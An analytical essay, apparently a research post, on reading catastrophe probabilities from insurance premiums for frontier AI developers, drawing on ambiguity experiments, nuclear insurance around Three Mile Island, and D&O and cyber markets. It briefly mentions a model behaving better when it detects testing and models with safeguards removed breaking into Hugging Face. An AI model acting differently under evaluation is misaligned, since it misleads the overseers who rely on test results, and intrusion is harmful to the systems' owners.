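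One-year premiums were on average 25 per cent higher when the firms gave a range than when both said 1 per cent, and 30 per cent higher when they disagreed. However, the average of 0.5 and 2 per cent is 1.25 per cent, so a risk-neutral insurer who used that average would also have charged 25 per cent more. Cabantous and colleagues allowed for this and still found that insurers were averse to ambiguity. But they put the expected loss for the averaged probability at $1,125, when 1.25 per cent of $100,000 is $1,250. Unless that is a misprint, their check made the aversion look bigger than it was. The median premiums are better evidence of aversion, because they were 50 to 92.5 per cent higher under ambiguity, which is more than averaging can explain.

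Insurers given conflicting expert forecasts charged more for flood and hurricane cover than insurers given a range the experts agreed on, but less for fire cover. Only the fire difference was statistically significant, so it is unclear whether disagreement between experts raises premiums more than an imprecise forecast they agree on.

The underwriters in the 1993 paper reacted about as strongly, although they had only a best guess and no range around it. When the size of the loss was known, an ambiguous probability raised their average price by 19 to 54 per cent, depending on the risk. Effects were much larger only in the warranty survey, where ambiguity made the median price for correlated breakdowns about nine times as high when the chance of a breakdown was 1 per cent. An underwriter pricing frontier AI would also have at most a best guess, and it is unclear which reaction would be more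 typical.

Professional training does not seem to remove aversion to ambiguity. Ilke Aydogan, Loïc Berger and a colleague designed an experiment to test whether people who price complicated risks for a living would be nearly immune to it. According to an account from Bocconi University, the 84 actuaries they tested at a conference in Berlin had 13 years' experience on average and were still averse to ambiguity.

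The insurers in the 1993 and 2011 papers were pricing hypothetical policies, so they lost no money if they set a bad price. Their multiples may be too high for a competitive market, where a less worried rival could offer a lower price, but about right for the single insurer that Trout's mandate would probably produce.

### A price is not a forecast

The 5.6 per cent in the example is a probability loaded for risk, the chance at which the premium would exactly cover expected claims and expenses. The insurer's forecast, meaning its best guess, was 1.4 per cent in the version with a multiple of four.

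Claims would show the difference between the forecast and the price. If the insurer sold 100 such policies for unrelated risks, a forecast of 1.4 per cent would lead it to expect one or two claims a year, but the premiums would cover five or six. If five or six claims arrived every year, the forecast would be far too low, even though the probability implied by the price would be almost exactly right.

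Loading can make a premium appear to contradict a developer's own estimate. Suppose the developer puts the yearly chance of a catastrophe that would cost it $100 million at 0.5 per cent, while the premium implies 5.6 per cent before any adjustment for loading. Loading could explain this elevenfold gap even if the insurer and the developer agree on the probability, because the median actuary in the warranty survey charged eleven times the expected loss for an ambiguous, correlated risk.

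If the developer claimed 1 in 100,000, the premium would be 5,600 times the expected loss, and aversion to ambiguity on the scale of these experiments could not explain that. Either most of the premium would be payment for capital, or the insurer would think the developer was too optimistic. An outsider could ask the insurer how much capital it held against the policy and what return its shareholders expected. If that return came to $3 million a year, $2.6 million would remain for expected loss and uncertainty. Dividing that by eleven gives a chance of about 0.24 per cent, still more than 200 times the developer's figure. However, the actuaries never priced anything as rare as 1 in 100,000, and the multiple might be larger for such risks.

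### Comparing two developers

It may be easier to learn which of two developers is riskier than how risky either one is. Suppose the insurer charges one developer $8 million and another $4 million for identical policies. The implied probabilities are 5.6 and 2.8 per cent if A is 1 for both developers, and 1.4 and 0.7 per cent if A is 4 for both. The first developer looks twice as risky either way. The share of catastrophes that lead to a claim also cancels out, as long as it is the same for both companies.

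The cancellation works only if the loading is a multiple of the expected loss, and the cost of capital probably isn't. Two policies with the same limit need about the same reserve, however likely a claim is. If that reserve costs $2 million a year for each developer, then after expenses and capital the insurer has $3.6 million left for expected claims against the riskier developer and $0.8 million for the other. That would make its expected loss on the riskier developer four and a half times as high, although the premium is only twice as high. So premiums may make developers look more alike than the insurer believes they are.

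Differences in uncertainty can do the opposite. In the tank scenario, underwriters charged 54 per cent more when the probability was ambiguous, although the best estimate was 1 per cent in both cases. A developer that let an insurer run its own tests might pay much less than a secretive competitor with an equally dangerous model. The ratio would then measure how much the insurer knew about each company as well as how dangerous its model was.

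The comparison also requires the same insurer, policy wording and year, because loadings can change a good deal while the risk stays the same. Trout's single insurer would help, as it would price every developer in the same way. But even a perfect ratio would not give the absolute level of risk. If one developer's risk is twice another's, their chances could be 2 and 1 per cent, or 1 in 50,000 and 1 in 100,000.

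Chernick and colleagues expected insurers to think a full payout more likely on policies for replacement electricity during a long shutdown than on policies for damage to the plant, since a reactor can be shut for months without much damage. The premiums, adjusted for expenses but not for A, came out in that order. This is some evidence that the relative prices made sense, but it isn't conclusive, because they also warned that A might vary widely between insurance programmes, enough to have put the premiums in the wrong order.

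## Were insurers' prices closer than official estimates on reactor accidents?

Nuclear power is the only industry where people have derived a probability of disaster from insurance premiums, had an official estimate to compare it with, and then seen a serious accident, at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. Trout relies on this case when he credits insurers with a better estimate than the government's. At first sight the insurers' estimate does seem closer, but how much closer depends on how one interprets their premiums.

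### How the pools set their prices

When American utilities began planning reactors in the 1950s, they wanted far more liability cover than any single insurer would sell. In 1956 insurers formed pools of more than a hundred companies each to share the risk. Together the pools could sell a reactor's owner $60 million of cover, and the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 added a government guarantee beyond that.

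Insurers had almost no accidents to learn from. Richard McClure's *A Review of Nuclear Energy Insurance* (1968) describes how committees of insurers set prices with advice from nuclear engineers. They began with a premium for the first $1 million of cover, based on the reactor's type, use, size, location and containment. Each further million cost a fixed percentage of that premium, starting at 50 per cent for each of the next four and 20 per cent for each of the five after that, and eventually falling to 2 per cent. If the first million cost $50,000, the full $74 million of cover available in 1968 cost $339,000. The minimum price for a power reactor was $1,000 per million.

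The pools worked hard to charge similar reactors similar amounts, but McClure admitted that it was "simply not known yet" whether their prices were too high or too low overall.

### Denenberg's 1 in 1,700

In November 1973 Herbert Denenberg, Pennsylvania's insurance commissioner, testified at the licensing hearing for Three Mile Island. He used the premiums for a typical reactor to estimate the chance of a serious accident. The economist William Wood, in *Nuclear Liability After Three Mile Island* (1981), later explained the method. Insurers charged $32,500 for the first million dollars of cover and only $1,000 for each million above $40 million. Denenberg assumed that expenses took 42 per cent of the premium, which left 58 per cent for claims:

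$1,000 × 0.58 ÷ $1,000,000 = 0.00058, or about 1 in 1,700 a year

(Wood's text misprints the figure as 0.0058, but his table has it right.) The calculation assumes that insurers are risk-neutral and make no unusual profit, so A is 1 in Chernick and colleagues' formula.

Wood did the same calculation for every layer of the $95 million of coverage then on sale. The last column of the table below shows his results multiplied by 500 reactor-years (one reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year), roughly the total that American reactors had accumulated when the accident happened.

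| Layer of cover | Price per $1 million | Implied yearly chance of a loss that large | Losses to expect in 500 reactor-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| First $1 million | $32,500 | 1 in 53 | 9.4 |
| $2–5 million | $16,250 | 1 in 106 | 4.7 |
| $6–10 million | $6,500 | 1 in 265 | 1.9 |
| $11–20 million | $3,250 | 1 in 531 | 0.9 |
| $21–40 million | $1,625 | 1 in 1,060 | 0.5 |
| $41–95 million | $1,000 | 1 in 1,700 | 0.3 |

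Up to $40 million, these prices follow McClure's percentages exactly. The insurers had not separately estimated the chance of a $30 million loss for this reactor. Their formula priced coverage at that level at a twentieth of the first million for every reactor, unless the minimum applied.

Above $40 million, the 1968 percentages would have given about $812 per million and then $650. Both are below the $1,000 minimum, so Denenberg's top rate was almost certainly the minimum charge. McClure argued for a minimum because companies needed a meaningful return for committing their money even if the hazard was "so remote as to be non-existent". He compared it to the fee a bank charges for keeping a loan available. According to Wood, the pools' general manager similarly said that no company would tie up its resources for less than $1,000 per million.

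Denenberg would therefore have got 1 in 1,700 even for a reactor that the insurers thought perfectly safe. The price still gives an upper limit on how likely they thought an accident was.

### The accident

The official estimate, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Reactor Safety Study, came in 1975, two years after Denenberg's. The study tried to list every event that could start an accident and traced the failures that might follow, with a probability for each. If the engineers missed a sequence, the total came out too low, and they could never be sure they had found them all. The study put the chance that a reactor's core would melt at about 1 in 20,000 a year. From its damage figures, Wood calculated that an accident as costly as Three Mile Island, where damage claims were settled for $25 million, should happen once in 33,000 reactor-years.

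The accident happened after about 500 reactor-years. If the Reactor Safety Study's rate of 1 in 33,000 reactor-years were correct, the chance of such an accident that early would have been only 1.5 per cent. At the insurers' rate for a loss of that size, 1 in 1,060, the chance would have been about 38 per cent. Wood concluded that the insurers had been wrong by a factor of about two and the Reactor Safety Study by a factor of about 66.

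This is fairly strong evidence against 1 in 33,000, but much weaker evidence for 1 in 1,060. With one accident in 500 reactor-years, the usual 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 1 in 90 to 1 in 20,000. The accident is consistent with many estimates, including some from people with no money at stake. In 1977 the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of nuclear power, had published rough corrections that raised the study's results by a factor of about 60. Wood thought the accident supported those corrections better than the insurers' estimate.

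The insurers' prices also look accurate partly because Wood compared the accident with only one layer. The price for the first million implies that American reactors should have had about nine accidents costing $1 million or more by 1979, but they had one. Chernick and colleagues put all other reactor-related liability claims at under $350,000 in total. The price of the first million probably had to cover most of the fixed cost of writing the policy, so it is a poor forecast. But the same may be true of other layers, and we know which one came closest only because we know what the accident cost.

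Even the size of the loss is uncertain. By 1981 the liability insurers had paid or settled about $28 million and set aside another $50 million. If they eventually paid out the whole reserve, the loss belongs in the top layer, and the insurers were wrong by a factor of more than three.

The probability implied by the pools' premiums was already lower than the accident rate, and accounting for loading, the amount charged above the expected loss, lowers it further. If the pools charged two to four times the expected loss, as many underwriters in Kunreuther and colleagues' surveys did, they put the chance of a loss like Three Mile Island at about 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 4,000. That is four to eight times too low, but still much closer than the official estimate of 1 in 33,000.

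### Reading the whole premium at once

Chernick and colleagues rejected Denenberg's layer-by-layer method for their own 1981 estimates. They were costing an insurance pool to pay for closing and cleaning up reactors, so they needed the chance of an accident bad enough to shut a reactor permanently. They explain in a footnote that the law required reactor owners to carry all the liability cover that private insurers would sell, so the prices of the separate layers might mean nothing to the insurer.

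Insurers have to price each layer of cover sensibly when buyers can refuse an overpriced one, but a buyer who must take every layer cares only about the total. In 1973 the total for a typical reactor was $250,000. The pools could have doubled the price of each million above $40 million and cut the price of the first few million to keep the total the same. Denenberg would then have found a chance of 1 in 860 instead of 1 in 1,700. If a law made frontier developers buy one large block of cover, the price of its highest layer might not reflect the insurers' estimate of the risk either.

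Chernick's team used the average premium for the whole policy, $380,000 a year for $160 million of cover in 1981. They allowed 30 per cent for expenses and assumed that 99 per cent of the insurers' losses would come from major accidents. A major accident would cost somewhere between $25 million, as at Three Mile Island, and the $160 million limit. If every amount in that range is equally likely, the average is about $93 million. If smaller amounts are likelier, in inverse proportion to their size, it is about $73 million. So:

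$380,000 × 0.7 × 0.99 ÷ $93,000,000 = about 1 in 353

$380,000 × 0.7 × 0.99 ÷ $73,000,000 = about 1 in 277

Chernick's team then used A to adjust for the other things that affect a premium. Interest earned before claims fall due lowers A to 0.76 of its starting value. The pools also refunded unused premiums after ten years, so a policy cost less than the premium charged, which raises A by a factor of 1.04 to 1.52. With both adjustments, and with the cheapest reactors' premiums included, the range for major liability losses becomes 1 in 571 to 1 in 219. Premiums from the commercial pool that insured damage to the reactors themselves gave a range of 1 in 622 to 1 in 307. The team settled on about 1 in 400, with extremes of about 1 in 750 and 1 in 200.

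They left risk aversion at 1.0 because they found no clear evidence that the insurers charged for it. They calculated that a total loss at one site would cost the American companies in the pools about 4 per cent of a year's profits. This is reasonable, but the surveys of underwriters suggest much more loading, and any extra loading would make 1 in 400 too high.

The utilities also ran two mutuals, whose premiums were much harder to interpret. Premiums for property damage cover implied accident odds of anywhere from 1 in 2,173 to 1 in 277, and those for the cost of replacement electricity implied 1 in 757 to 1 in 64. The ranges were wide because the premium was only a deposit. Both mutuals could demand more money from members after an accident, up to fourteen times the annual premium in one case, and both could return money after a quiet year. An insurer owned jointly by AI developers might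 well work the same way, which would make its premiums about as hard to interpret.

### Trout's comparison

Trout calls the 1 in 400 from Chernick's team the insurers' estimate of core damage frequency and compares it with the Reactor Safety Study's 1 in 20,000. Both numbers are in the 1981 report, but the 1 in 400 is the chance of a very large insurance claim, while the 1 in 20,000 is the chance that a core melts.

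The study estimated that most meltdowns would do less than $1 million of damage to other people's property. But liability insurers paid out $25 million after Three Mile Island, where little radiation escaped. Chernick's team suspected that the study had not counted costs of that kind. They called the two estimates very different but not necessarily inconsistent, and offered four possible reasons for the gap: the study might be biased, it might cover different accidents, the insurers might be relying on other information, or the team's own model of premiums might have left something out.

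The different definitions probably don't explain a gap that wide. Even if every meltdown cost the liability insurers the full $160 million, they calculated, the study's probability would justify a premium of only about $12,700. The average premium per reactor was thirty times that.

The accident is also evidence against the study's own estimate of meltdown risk, because part of the core at Three Mile Island did melt. At the estimated rate of 1 in 20,000 a year, the chance of a meltdown within the 517 reactor-years that Chernick's team counted for ordinary American reactors would be about 2.5 per cent. But the study gave a 90 per cent confidence range of five times higher or lower. At the highest rate in that range, 1 in 4,000, the chance would be 12 per cent, which is unlikely but not extraordinary. The commission later withdrew the study as an official document because its findings were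 unreliable.

### Hindsight

Premiums in 1981 seem to have reflected Three Mile Island very little, even though the accident was well known by then. Business Insurance (1976) reported that, according to the pool's spokesmen, the pool had never raised its rates since it began in 1957. Extending the 1973 prices to $160 million of cover, at $1,000 for each extra million, gives $315,000. The 1981 average was about a fifth higher than that, and some of the increase may be due to newer reactors being larger.

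We can also apply the 1981 method to the 1973 premium, which was $250,000 for $95 million of cover. With the same assumptions about expenses and the smallest major accident, this gives a probability between 1 in 300 and 1 in 350. That is nearly the same as the 1981 result before adjustment, even though insurers set the 1973 price well before the accident. It is also five times the probability that Denenberg found in the same set of prices, so the choice of method changed the estimate more than the accident did.

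Hindsight did affect some of the other numbers. The lower end of the range for a major loss, $25 million, was the settlement for the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. For property cover, Chernick's team used a record dominated by that accident to calculate that the largest accidents account for 75 per cent of losses. McClure's *An Actuarial Note on Experience Rating Nuclear Property Insurance* (1972) describes how five actuaries approached a similar question when the largest claim to date was about $3.5 million. Records of large fires suggested that well under half of the money for claims should go to losses above $5 million. The actuaries chose half because engineers and underwriters thought contamination made a catastrophe much likelier. Using half instead of 75 per cent would lower the property pool's implied chance of a major accident by a third before any other adjustment.

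The same actuaries designed a formula that gave large losses very little weight, to keep rates from swinging wildly. A $50 million loss in 1972, more than the pools had earned in property premiums since they began, would have raised rates by 6 per cent. We can't tell from prices that move so little whether the insurers had changed their view of the risk.

### No competitors

The pools also had no competitors to hold their prices down. Shareholder-owned and mutual insurers had separate pools, but these charged identical rates, set them in joint meetings and reinsured each other. Decades later, PropertyCasualty360's *New Dawn For Nuclear Insurers?* (2001) still described reactor liability as their successor's "uncontested business". If monopoly profit inflated the premiums, the insurers' real estimate of the risk was lower than the premiums imply, and closer to the government's.

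However, the refunds left little room for profit. About 70 per cent of each liability premium went into a reserve fund. Insurers could use this money only for claims and their costs, and had to refund the rest to policyholders ten years later. McClure calculated that the 1968 refund returned about 99 per cent of what policyholders had put into the fund in 1958. According to *Price-Anderson Act*, an article giving the insurance industry's view, the pools had at one point refunded $9.7 million out of $12.7 million. Companies gain little from an overcharge they mostly have to hand back, so greed seems an unlikely explanation for a price thirty times too high.

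The refunds also removed much of the penalty for guessing too high. The pools' customers had to buy insurance, had no other seller to turn to, and eventually got most of their money back. Their main complaint, McClure wrote, was that the fund tied up their cash for ten years. If the pools charged too little, their members had to cover the shortfall. The insurers therefore had good reason to set prices high, and the accident happened to make the higher estimate look right.

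The refunds would change Denenberg's figure too. At 7.6 per cent interest, the average for safe three-year investments in the 1970s, a dollar returned after ten years is worth 48 cents when the premium is paid. If the pools expected to refund everything they did not spend on expenses, the part of the premium meant for claims was worth only about half its face value. That would lower his figure from 1 in 1,700 to about 1 in 3,300. By 1981 the refunds made less difference, because interest rates were higher and, with so many reactors, ten years without a major claim had become unlikely.

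### The record since 1981

No American power reactor has had a comparable accident since. About 70 were in operation in 1981 and 103 in 2001, so they must have run for at least 1,700 reactor-years between those dates. At a rate of 1 in 400 reactor-years, we would expect about four more accidents in that time, and the chance of none would be little more than 1 per cent.

Assuming roughly 95 reactors a year since 2001, the whole American record is now one such accident in about 4,600 reactor-years. The estimate Chernick's team took from premiums, 1 in 400, was more than eleven times that rate. The official estimate of 1 in 20,000 was closer, at about a quarter of the rate. Denenberg's 1 in 1,700 was closer than either, although it came from a minimum charge.

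Regulators and operators made major changes after Three Mile Island, so the reactors of the 1990s differed from those the pools priced in 1973. If the changes worked, the insurers may have been about right for the 1970s and much too pessimistic for later decades. Trout cites a 1992 Nuclear Regulatory Commission study that inferred core-damage risk from actual events, and he reads it as confirming that the insurers' figure was the more accurate. The study is better evidence than one accident, but it doesn't show whether the insurers had good information about the risk or simply picked a cautious number.

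The insurers have a stronger claim to knowing which plants are more dangerous. In 1981 annual liability premiums ran from $273,000 to $750,000, but size and location accounted for most of the difference. Premiums were higher near cities because an accident there would cost more, even if it was no more likely. American Nuclear Insurers, which now runs the pool, also inspects each site and assigns it an engineering rating factor that can add a surcharge to the basic premium. Trout reports that these ratings correlate with the regulator's reports on the plants and with a safety index kept by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body.

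The regulator's reports are a weak check, because the insurer's inspectors could have read them. The institute's index is usually private, so agreement with it is stronger evidence, unless the insurer had access to that too. Both comparisons are between one set of expert ratings and another. No American reactor has had a serious accident since 1979, so nobody can check whether the plants that paid a surcharge were more likely to have one.

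## How much can insurers find out about a particular developer?

The nuclear insurer's ratings of power plants may match other experts' ratings only because the insurer and the experts read the same inspection reports. An AI insurer would have the same problem if most of what it knew about a developer came from the developer.

Suppose a developer and an insurer each estimate the yearly chance of a catastrophe. Each is typically out by a factor of ten, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. Averaging the two cancels some of the error, and how much depends on whether they tend to make the same mistakes. Statisticians measure the size of errors by their variance, which is the average squared error. They measure the link between two sets of errors by a correlation, which is 0 when the errors are unrelated and 1 when they always match. For two estimates with equal variance:

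variance of the average = variance of one estimate × (1 + correlation) ÷ 2

Averaging two estimates cuts the variance by 50 per cent if their errors are independent, but by only 5 per cent if the errors have a correlation of 0.9. In the example, the typical error would fall from a factor of ten to about five with independent estimates, but only to 9.4 with correlated ones. (These figures are calculated from the logarithms of the probabilities.) Asking more insurers would hardly help if they all had the same information. With a correlation of 0.9 between every pair, the average of a hundred estimates would still typically be out by a factor of 8.9.

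Correlated estimates also look more reliable than they are. If the errors were independent, the developer's and insurer's estimates would typically differ by a factor of about 26, so it would be clear that at least one was badly wrong. At a correlation of 0.9, they would typically differ by a factor of 2.8. Many people would take that as confirmation, although both could easily be off by a factor of ten in the same direction.

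A less accurate estimate can be more useful than a more accurate one if its errors are independent. Suppose an insurer is typically out by a factor of a hundred, but its errors are unrelated to the developer's. An average that gave the developer's estimate four times the weight of the insurer's would have a variance 20 per cent lower than the developer's estimate alone. If the insurer were as accurate as the developer but their errors correlated at 0.9, averaging the two would lower the variance by only 5 per cent. But if the less accurate insurer's errors correlated with the developer's at 0.5 or more, there would be no reason to move towards its estimate at all. An insurer's sources therefore matter as well as its skill.

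### Forms, warranties and system cards

Insurers usually start with an application form. Directors' and officers' (D&O) insurance pays when shareholders or others sue a company's managers. Its application forms ask about past lawsuits, business plans, the managers' careers and who owns the company, according to *The Directors' and Officers' Insurance Premium* (Core, 2000). At each renewal, the company reports only what has changed. Cyber insurers send long questionnaires about security. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) points out that a company can truthfully answer that it encrypts its data even if it does so badly, or that it uses multi-factor authentication even if it has overlooked some old accounts.

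Underwriters have begun to ask AI companies for model cards (a developer's own description of a model and its tests), evaluation results and records of bias testing, according to the interviewer in Help Net Security's *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?* David Halbreich, the lawyer in the interview, represents policyholders in disputes with insurers. He advises risk managers, the employees who buy a company's insurance, to state which internal policies the company has, since they cannot as easily vouch that staff follow them. They can also limit their statement to their own knowledge. At a frontier developer, which controls both the answers and who gives them, the person who signs the insurer's form may honestly know very little about what the research teams are doing.

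An insurer that discovers a false answer may be able to void the policy (rescission). This gives the company a reason to be honest, and Core relies on that incentive when he assumes that the insurer and the company have similar beliefs about the risk. Baker and Griffith (2007), in *Predicting Corporate Governance Risk*, also call rescission an important mechanism, but a lawyer told them that insurers find these cases hard to win. Insurers had tried and failed to void cover for Dennis Kozlowski of Tyco and Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, both at the centre of corporate scandals. Halbreich wants policies to rule out voiding the whole contract over a misstatement.

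Even a strong right to void a policy would do little about the errors that matter most here, which are a developer's sincere mistakes about safety. Insurers could use the right against a developer that hides what it knows, but one that sincerely believes its model is safe has said nothing false. The threat of losing coverage is also weakest in the largest disasters, because a developer that can't pay the damages goes bankrupt whether or not the insurer pays, and the victims would bear most of the cost of a voided policy.

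Model documentation is more informative than an insurer's form. A frontier developer's system card can run to hundreds of pages and is free to read. But the developer chooses the tests, interprets the results and decides what to publish. California's SB 53 requires large AI companies to report their risks and safeguards, though *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) notes that it caps financial penalties at $1 million. When Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", an insurer that relied on the company's documents would presumably have raised its own estimate at about the same time, and to an outsider the two changes would have looked like independent judgments.

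Some errors would remain in the documents even if the developer filled out the form honestly. If a model behaves better when it detects that it is being tested, the developer's results will understate the risk, and so will every estimate that uses them.

### Tests and audits

D&O underwriters do a lot of their own research. They read regulatory filings and analysts' reports and hire forensic accountants to look for weak controls. One leading insurer told Baker and Griffith that since 1996 it had kept a database of directors and officers whom shareholders had sued. An AI insurer could research developers' safety records and their executives' careers in a similar way, without asking the developers for anything.

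An insurer could also pay to use a released model, as anyone can, and test how readily it helps attack a computer network or how easily users get round its safeguards. But the developer controls access to unreleased models, versions without safeguards, training records and information about how its own staff use models, and much of the danger may lie there. An insurer that had tested only OpenAI's public products would not have seen the models with their safeguards off, as they were when they broke into Hugging Face.

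An insurer without its own testers has to hire them from a small community. For example, one of the founders of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, Rajiv Dattani, is a board member and former chief operating officer of METR, and its chief executive, Rune Kvist, used to lead a product team's work at Anthropic, according to the biographies published with Trout and colleagues' article. METR reviewed Anthropic's Risk Report. These connections probably help the company understand frontier models better than an ordinary insurer could. They also make it more likely that the developer, the tester and the insurer share the same assumptions about which dangers to look for.

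An outside auditor might see more, depending on who hires the auditor and sets the scope. Under the FRONTIER Act, developers would typically choose and pay their verifiers, so an insurer reading the reports would get a second opinion on evidence the developer had supplied. A developer would find it much harder to influence auditors who worked inside the company with an employee's access and reported to the insurer. It would still know far more than the auditors, but it would no longer decide which facts the insurer learned.

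Certification is a cheaper form of audit. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) is developing technical standards and audits, including AIUC-1, its standard for AI agents. Trout and colleagues hope that business customers will insist on insurance, and that vendors will then adopt the safeguards insurers require. That might work well for a company selling a customer-service agent. But a certificate reduces a lot of information to a pass or a fail, so it can't distinguish between frontier developers if they all pass. An AIUC employee, writing for the Institute for Law & AI, asks whether outside verification will turn into "box-ticking exercises".

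Cyber insurance suggests that buyers and sellers can do business without much verification. CSIS notes that the cyber market never developed a way to verify clients' claims about their security. CSIS thinks the same gap is the most fundamental problem in insuring generative AI, because insurers cannot see which models a client runs, for what purpose, or whether the controls it claims to have exist. An insurer covering a frontier developer at least knows who made the model, but it still cannot see what the model is used for or whether the claimed controls exist.

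### What claims reveal

The developer has the least control over claims, since other people bring them. In October 2012, when the Department of Homeland Security gathered experts to discuss cyber insurance, many in government and industry expected insurers to learn from claims which security measures stopped attacks, offer discounts for those measures, and update their advice every year. Schwarcz and Wolff write that this didn't happen. Companies failed to report many attacks, and attackers changed their methods, so last year's losses were a poor guide to next year's. Insurers may also have avoided collecting detailed accounts of incidents, for fear that people suing their clients would obtain them. In 2022 the federal government passed a law to collect the data itself.

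Claims data would be even less informative about catastrophes at frontier developers, because there are few developers and, one hopes, few catastrophes. If an insurer covered five developers for ten years without a catastrophe, it could conclude, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, only that the average yearly chance per developer was below about 6 per cent. That record would be consistent with both a developer's figure of 1 in 1,000 and a critic's figure of 1 in 50.

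An insurer could learn more from smaller incidents, which happen more often, as long as it heard about them. The break-ins of summer 2026 seem to have produced no claims, and much of what outsiders know about them came from the developers. A policy could require a developer to report such incidents to its insurer even if no one sued. The insurer would still depend on the developer to notice them and describe them fairly.

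### Do insurers charge badly run companies more?

A directors and officers (D&O) insurer has to judge how well a company controls its managers, which outsiders find hard to see. If premiums for this cover differ between well-run and badly run companies, insurers can use private information about a particular client to set its premium.

Core tested this with Canadian companies because Canadian rules, unlike American ones, made them disclose their D&O policies. He began with 246 companies whose financial years ended between June 1993 and May 1994, and had complete premium data for 110. He used nine measures of governance, such as how many directors came from outside the company and how many of those had joined since the chief executive did, and six measures of business risk, including the company's size, its profitability and whether its shares traded in the United States. He then measured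 how well these, together with the part of the policy limit they did not predict, explained the premiums.

They explained about 76 per cent of the variation (strictly, in the logarithm of the premium). All six business measures mattered, and so did five of the nine governance measures. Combining the governance measures into one index, Core found that a company whose governance was one standard deviation weaker than average paid about 32 per cent more than an otherwise similar company. (Roughly one company in six is that weak or weaker, if the index has a typical bell-shaped distribution.)

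Core also looked at chief executives' pay. Earlier research had linked unusually high pay to weak governance and poor later performance. In his data, companies whose premiums were high relative to their business risk also tended to overpay their chief executives, which he took as confirmation that insurers had spotted weak governance. But the companies published what they paid, and several underwriters later told Baker and Griffith that they treat executive pay as a key sign of how well a board controls its managers. Insurers may have charged more because the pay was high. The nine governance measures were public too, since they came from the documents companies send to shareholders before annual meetings. So Core's results show that premiums reflected known weaknesses, but not whether insurers had found any that an ordinary investor could not.

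Core did not run a direct test, which would have been to check whether the companies with high premiums later faced more lawsuits. He also assumed that companies and insurers had similar beliefs about the risk, which is a problem for anyone who wants a second estimate. If the insurer believes whatever the company believes, the premium is a way to learn the company's private opinion. That would be useful when the company won't publish its opinion, but it would not correct the company's mistakes.

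To learn how underwriters set prices, Baker and Griffith interviewed 41 people in the American D&O market between late 2004 and early 2006, including 21 underwriters from 14 insurers, six brokers and three actuaries. Underwriters met the client's senior managers, often the chief financial officer, and usually signed confidentiality agreements so that the managers could speak freely. All the underwriters said they judged each client individually, and none was willing to insure a share of the whole market and rely on the average.

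Underwriters asked mostly about people, including how bad news travelled up the company and whether staff followed the rules in practice. One asked a manufacturer's finance chief whether the company had ever polluted an aquifer. The finance chief replied that it was a small aquifer and argued that the legal limit was ridiculous. The underwriter concluded that he was a bad risk because he thought about how the law ought to apply to him instead of fixing the problem.

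Underwriters began with a simple pricing formula. Every insurer used the company's market value, most used its industry, and many used the volatility of its share price. Underwriters then adjusted the price at their discretion for everything else, including culture and character. A broker put the usual adjustment at up to 40 per cent either way. Within that range, the worst-run company pays at most 2.3 times as much as the best-run company of the same size and type (1.4 ÷ 0.6), even if the underwriter thinks it ten times as likely to face a ruinous lawsuit.

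The actuaries doubted that underwriters applied their judgment consistently. One complained that experienced underwriters felt they knew the right price for a large company from following the market every day, and left assistants to enter the supporting data. Competition made prices even less informative. A large company bought its cover from many insurers in layers, together called a tower. The insurers of the upper layers saw the first insurer's price before quoting their own, and some just applied a discount to it. A tower with ten insurers may therefore contain only one or two independent opinions, and the same could be true if a dozen insurers ever share the cover for a frontier developer.

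Baker and Griffith could not measure how much governance affected prices, because insurers would not give them figures. One actuary remembered little discussion of corporate governance before 2002, when Enron and other scandals had caught insurers by surprise. This seems to conflict with Core's finding that Canadian insurers were already pricing governance in 1993 and 1994. Insurers in Canada may have behaved differently, or underwriters may have been judging "character" without calling it governance. Core's measures may also have reflected some other feature of the companies, although his results held up when he checked several, such as debt and share-price volatility.

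### Cyber insurance and the price of a questionnaire

Cyber insurers had the same opportunity and seem to have used it less. *Content analysis of cyber insurance policies* (Romanosky, Ablon and colleagues, 2019) examined documents that American insurers had filed with state regulators, including their questionnaires and the schedules they used to calculate premiums. Many insurers charged a flat rate. Others adjusted it for the client's revenue, assets and industry, and only the more sophisticated ones considered security measures, according to Romanosky's summary for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Some had borrowed their rates from other kinds of insurance, according to slides that Romanosky and colleagues presented at the Federal Trade Commission.

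Such a schedule can reveal little about a particular company's risk, even when it includes security. Suppose the rate for a company with $50 million in revenue is $10,000, hospitals pay 1.2 times that, and answers about security move the price by up to 10 per cent either way. The hospital with the best answers would pay $10,800 and the one with the worst would pay $13,200. Even if the second hospital were five times as likely to suffer a serious attack, its premium would be only about 22 per cent higher.

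Cyber insurers' pricing methods may be less crude than their regulatory filings suggest. Baker and Griffith concluded that D&O insurers' filings were a poor guide to actual prices. One underwriter admitted that his company filed a traditional method to satisfy the state and kept its real formula secret so that rivals could not copy it. Cyber insurers could be doing the same.

Schwarcz and Wolff, a law professor and a cybersecurity scholar, reach a similar conclusion about the market as a whole. They say that most cyber insurers price by revenue and industry, because a proper technical examination of a large company's network takes time and skill that insurers mostly lack. It also costs money, which an insurer competing for customers in a fast-growing market has little reason to spend. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, argued in a May 2026 public comment that cyber insurance was still failing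 to improve its customers' security. That is what we would expect if prices ignored security, but it is weak evidence that they do, since customers might also ignore an accurate but small discount.

Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurance to go the same way, because AI systems are harder to assess than ordinary networks, the technology changes quickly, and even the people who build it disagree about how to make it safe. They concede that past data could in principle be a better guide for AI, since many AI failures are accidents rather than attacks, and they accept that relying on past data already works for narrow products like the performance guarantees some insurers sell. They doubt it will work for the larger risks. AI losses also fall under several kinds of policy, which may give insurers fewer chances to build expertise in any one of them.

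### Three replies

A crude price can be a good estimate of total risk even when it reveals little about each client. An insurer with a thousand clients can misjudge every one and still make money, provided its mistakes average out. Schwarcz and Wolff agree that revenue and sector may be enough to keep insurers solvent. Insurers can learn a lot from size alone. Core cites a 1993 survey which found that American companies with more than $1 billion in assets were over ten times as likely to face a D&O lawsuit as those with less than $100 million.

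This reply is weaker for frontier AI because insurers lack claims to learn from. A cyber insurer whose average price is too low finds out from its losses within a few years and adjusts. An insurer that covers five developers and has seen no catastrophes can't use losses to tell whether its average price is too low.

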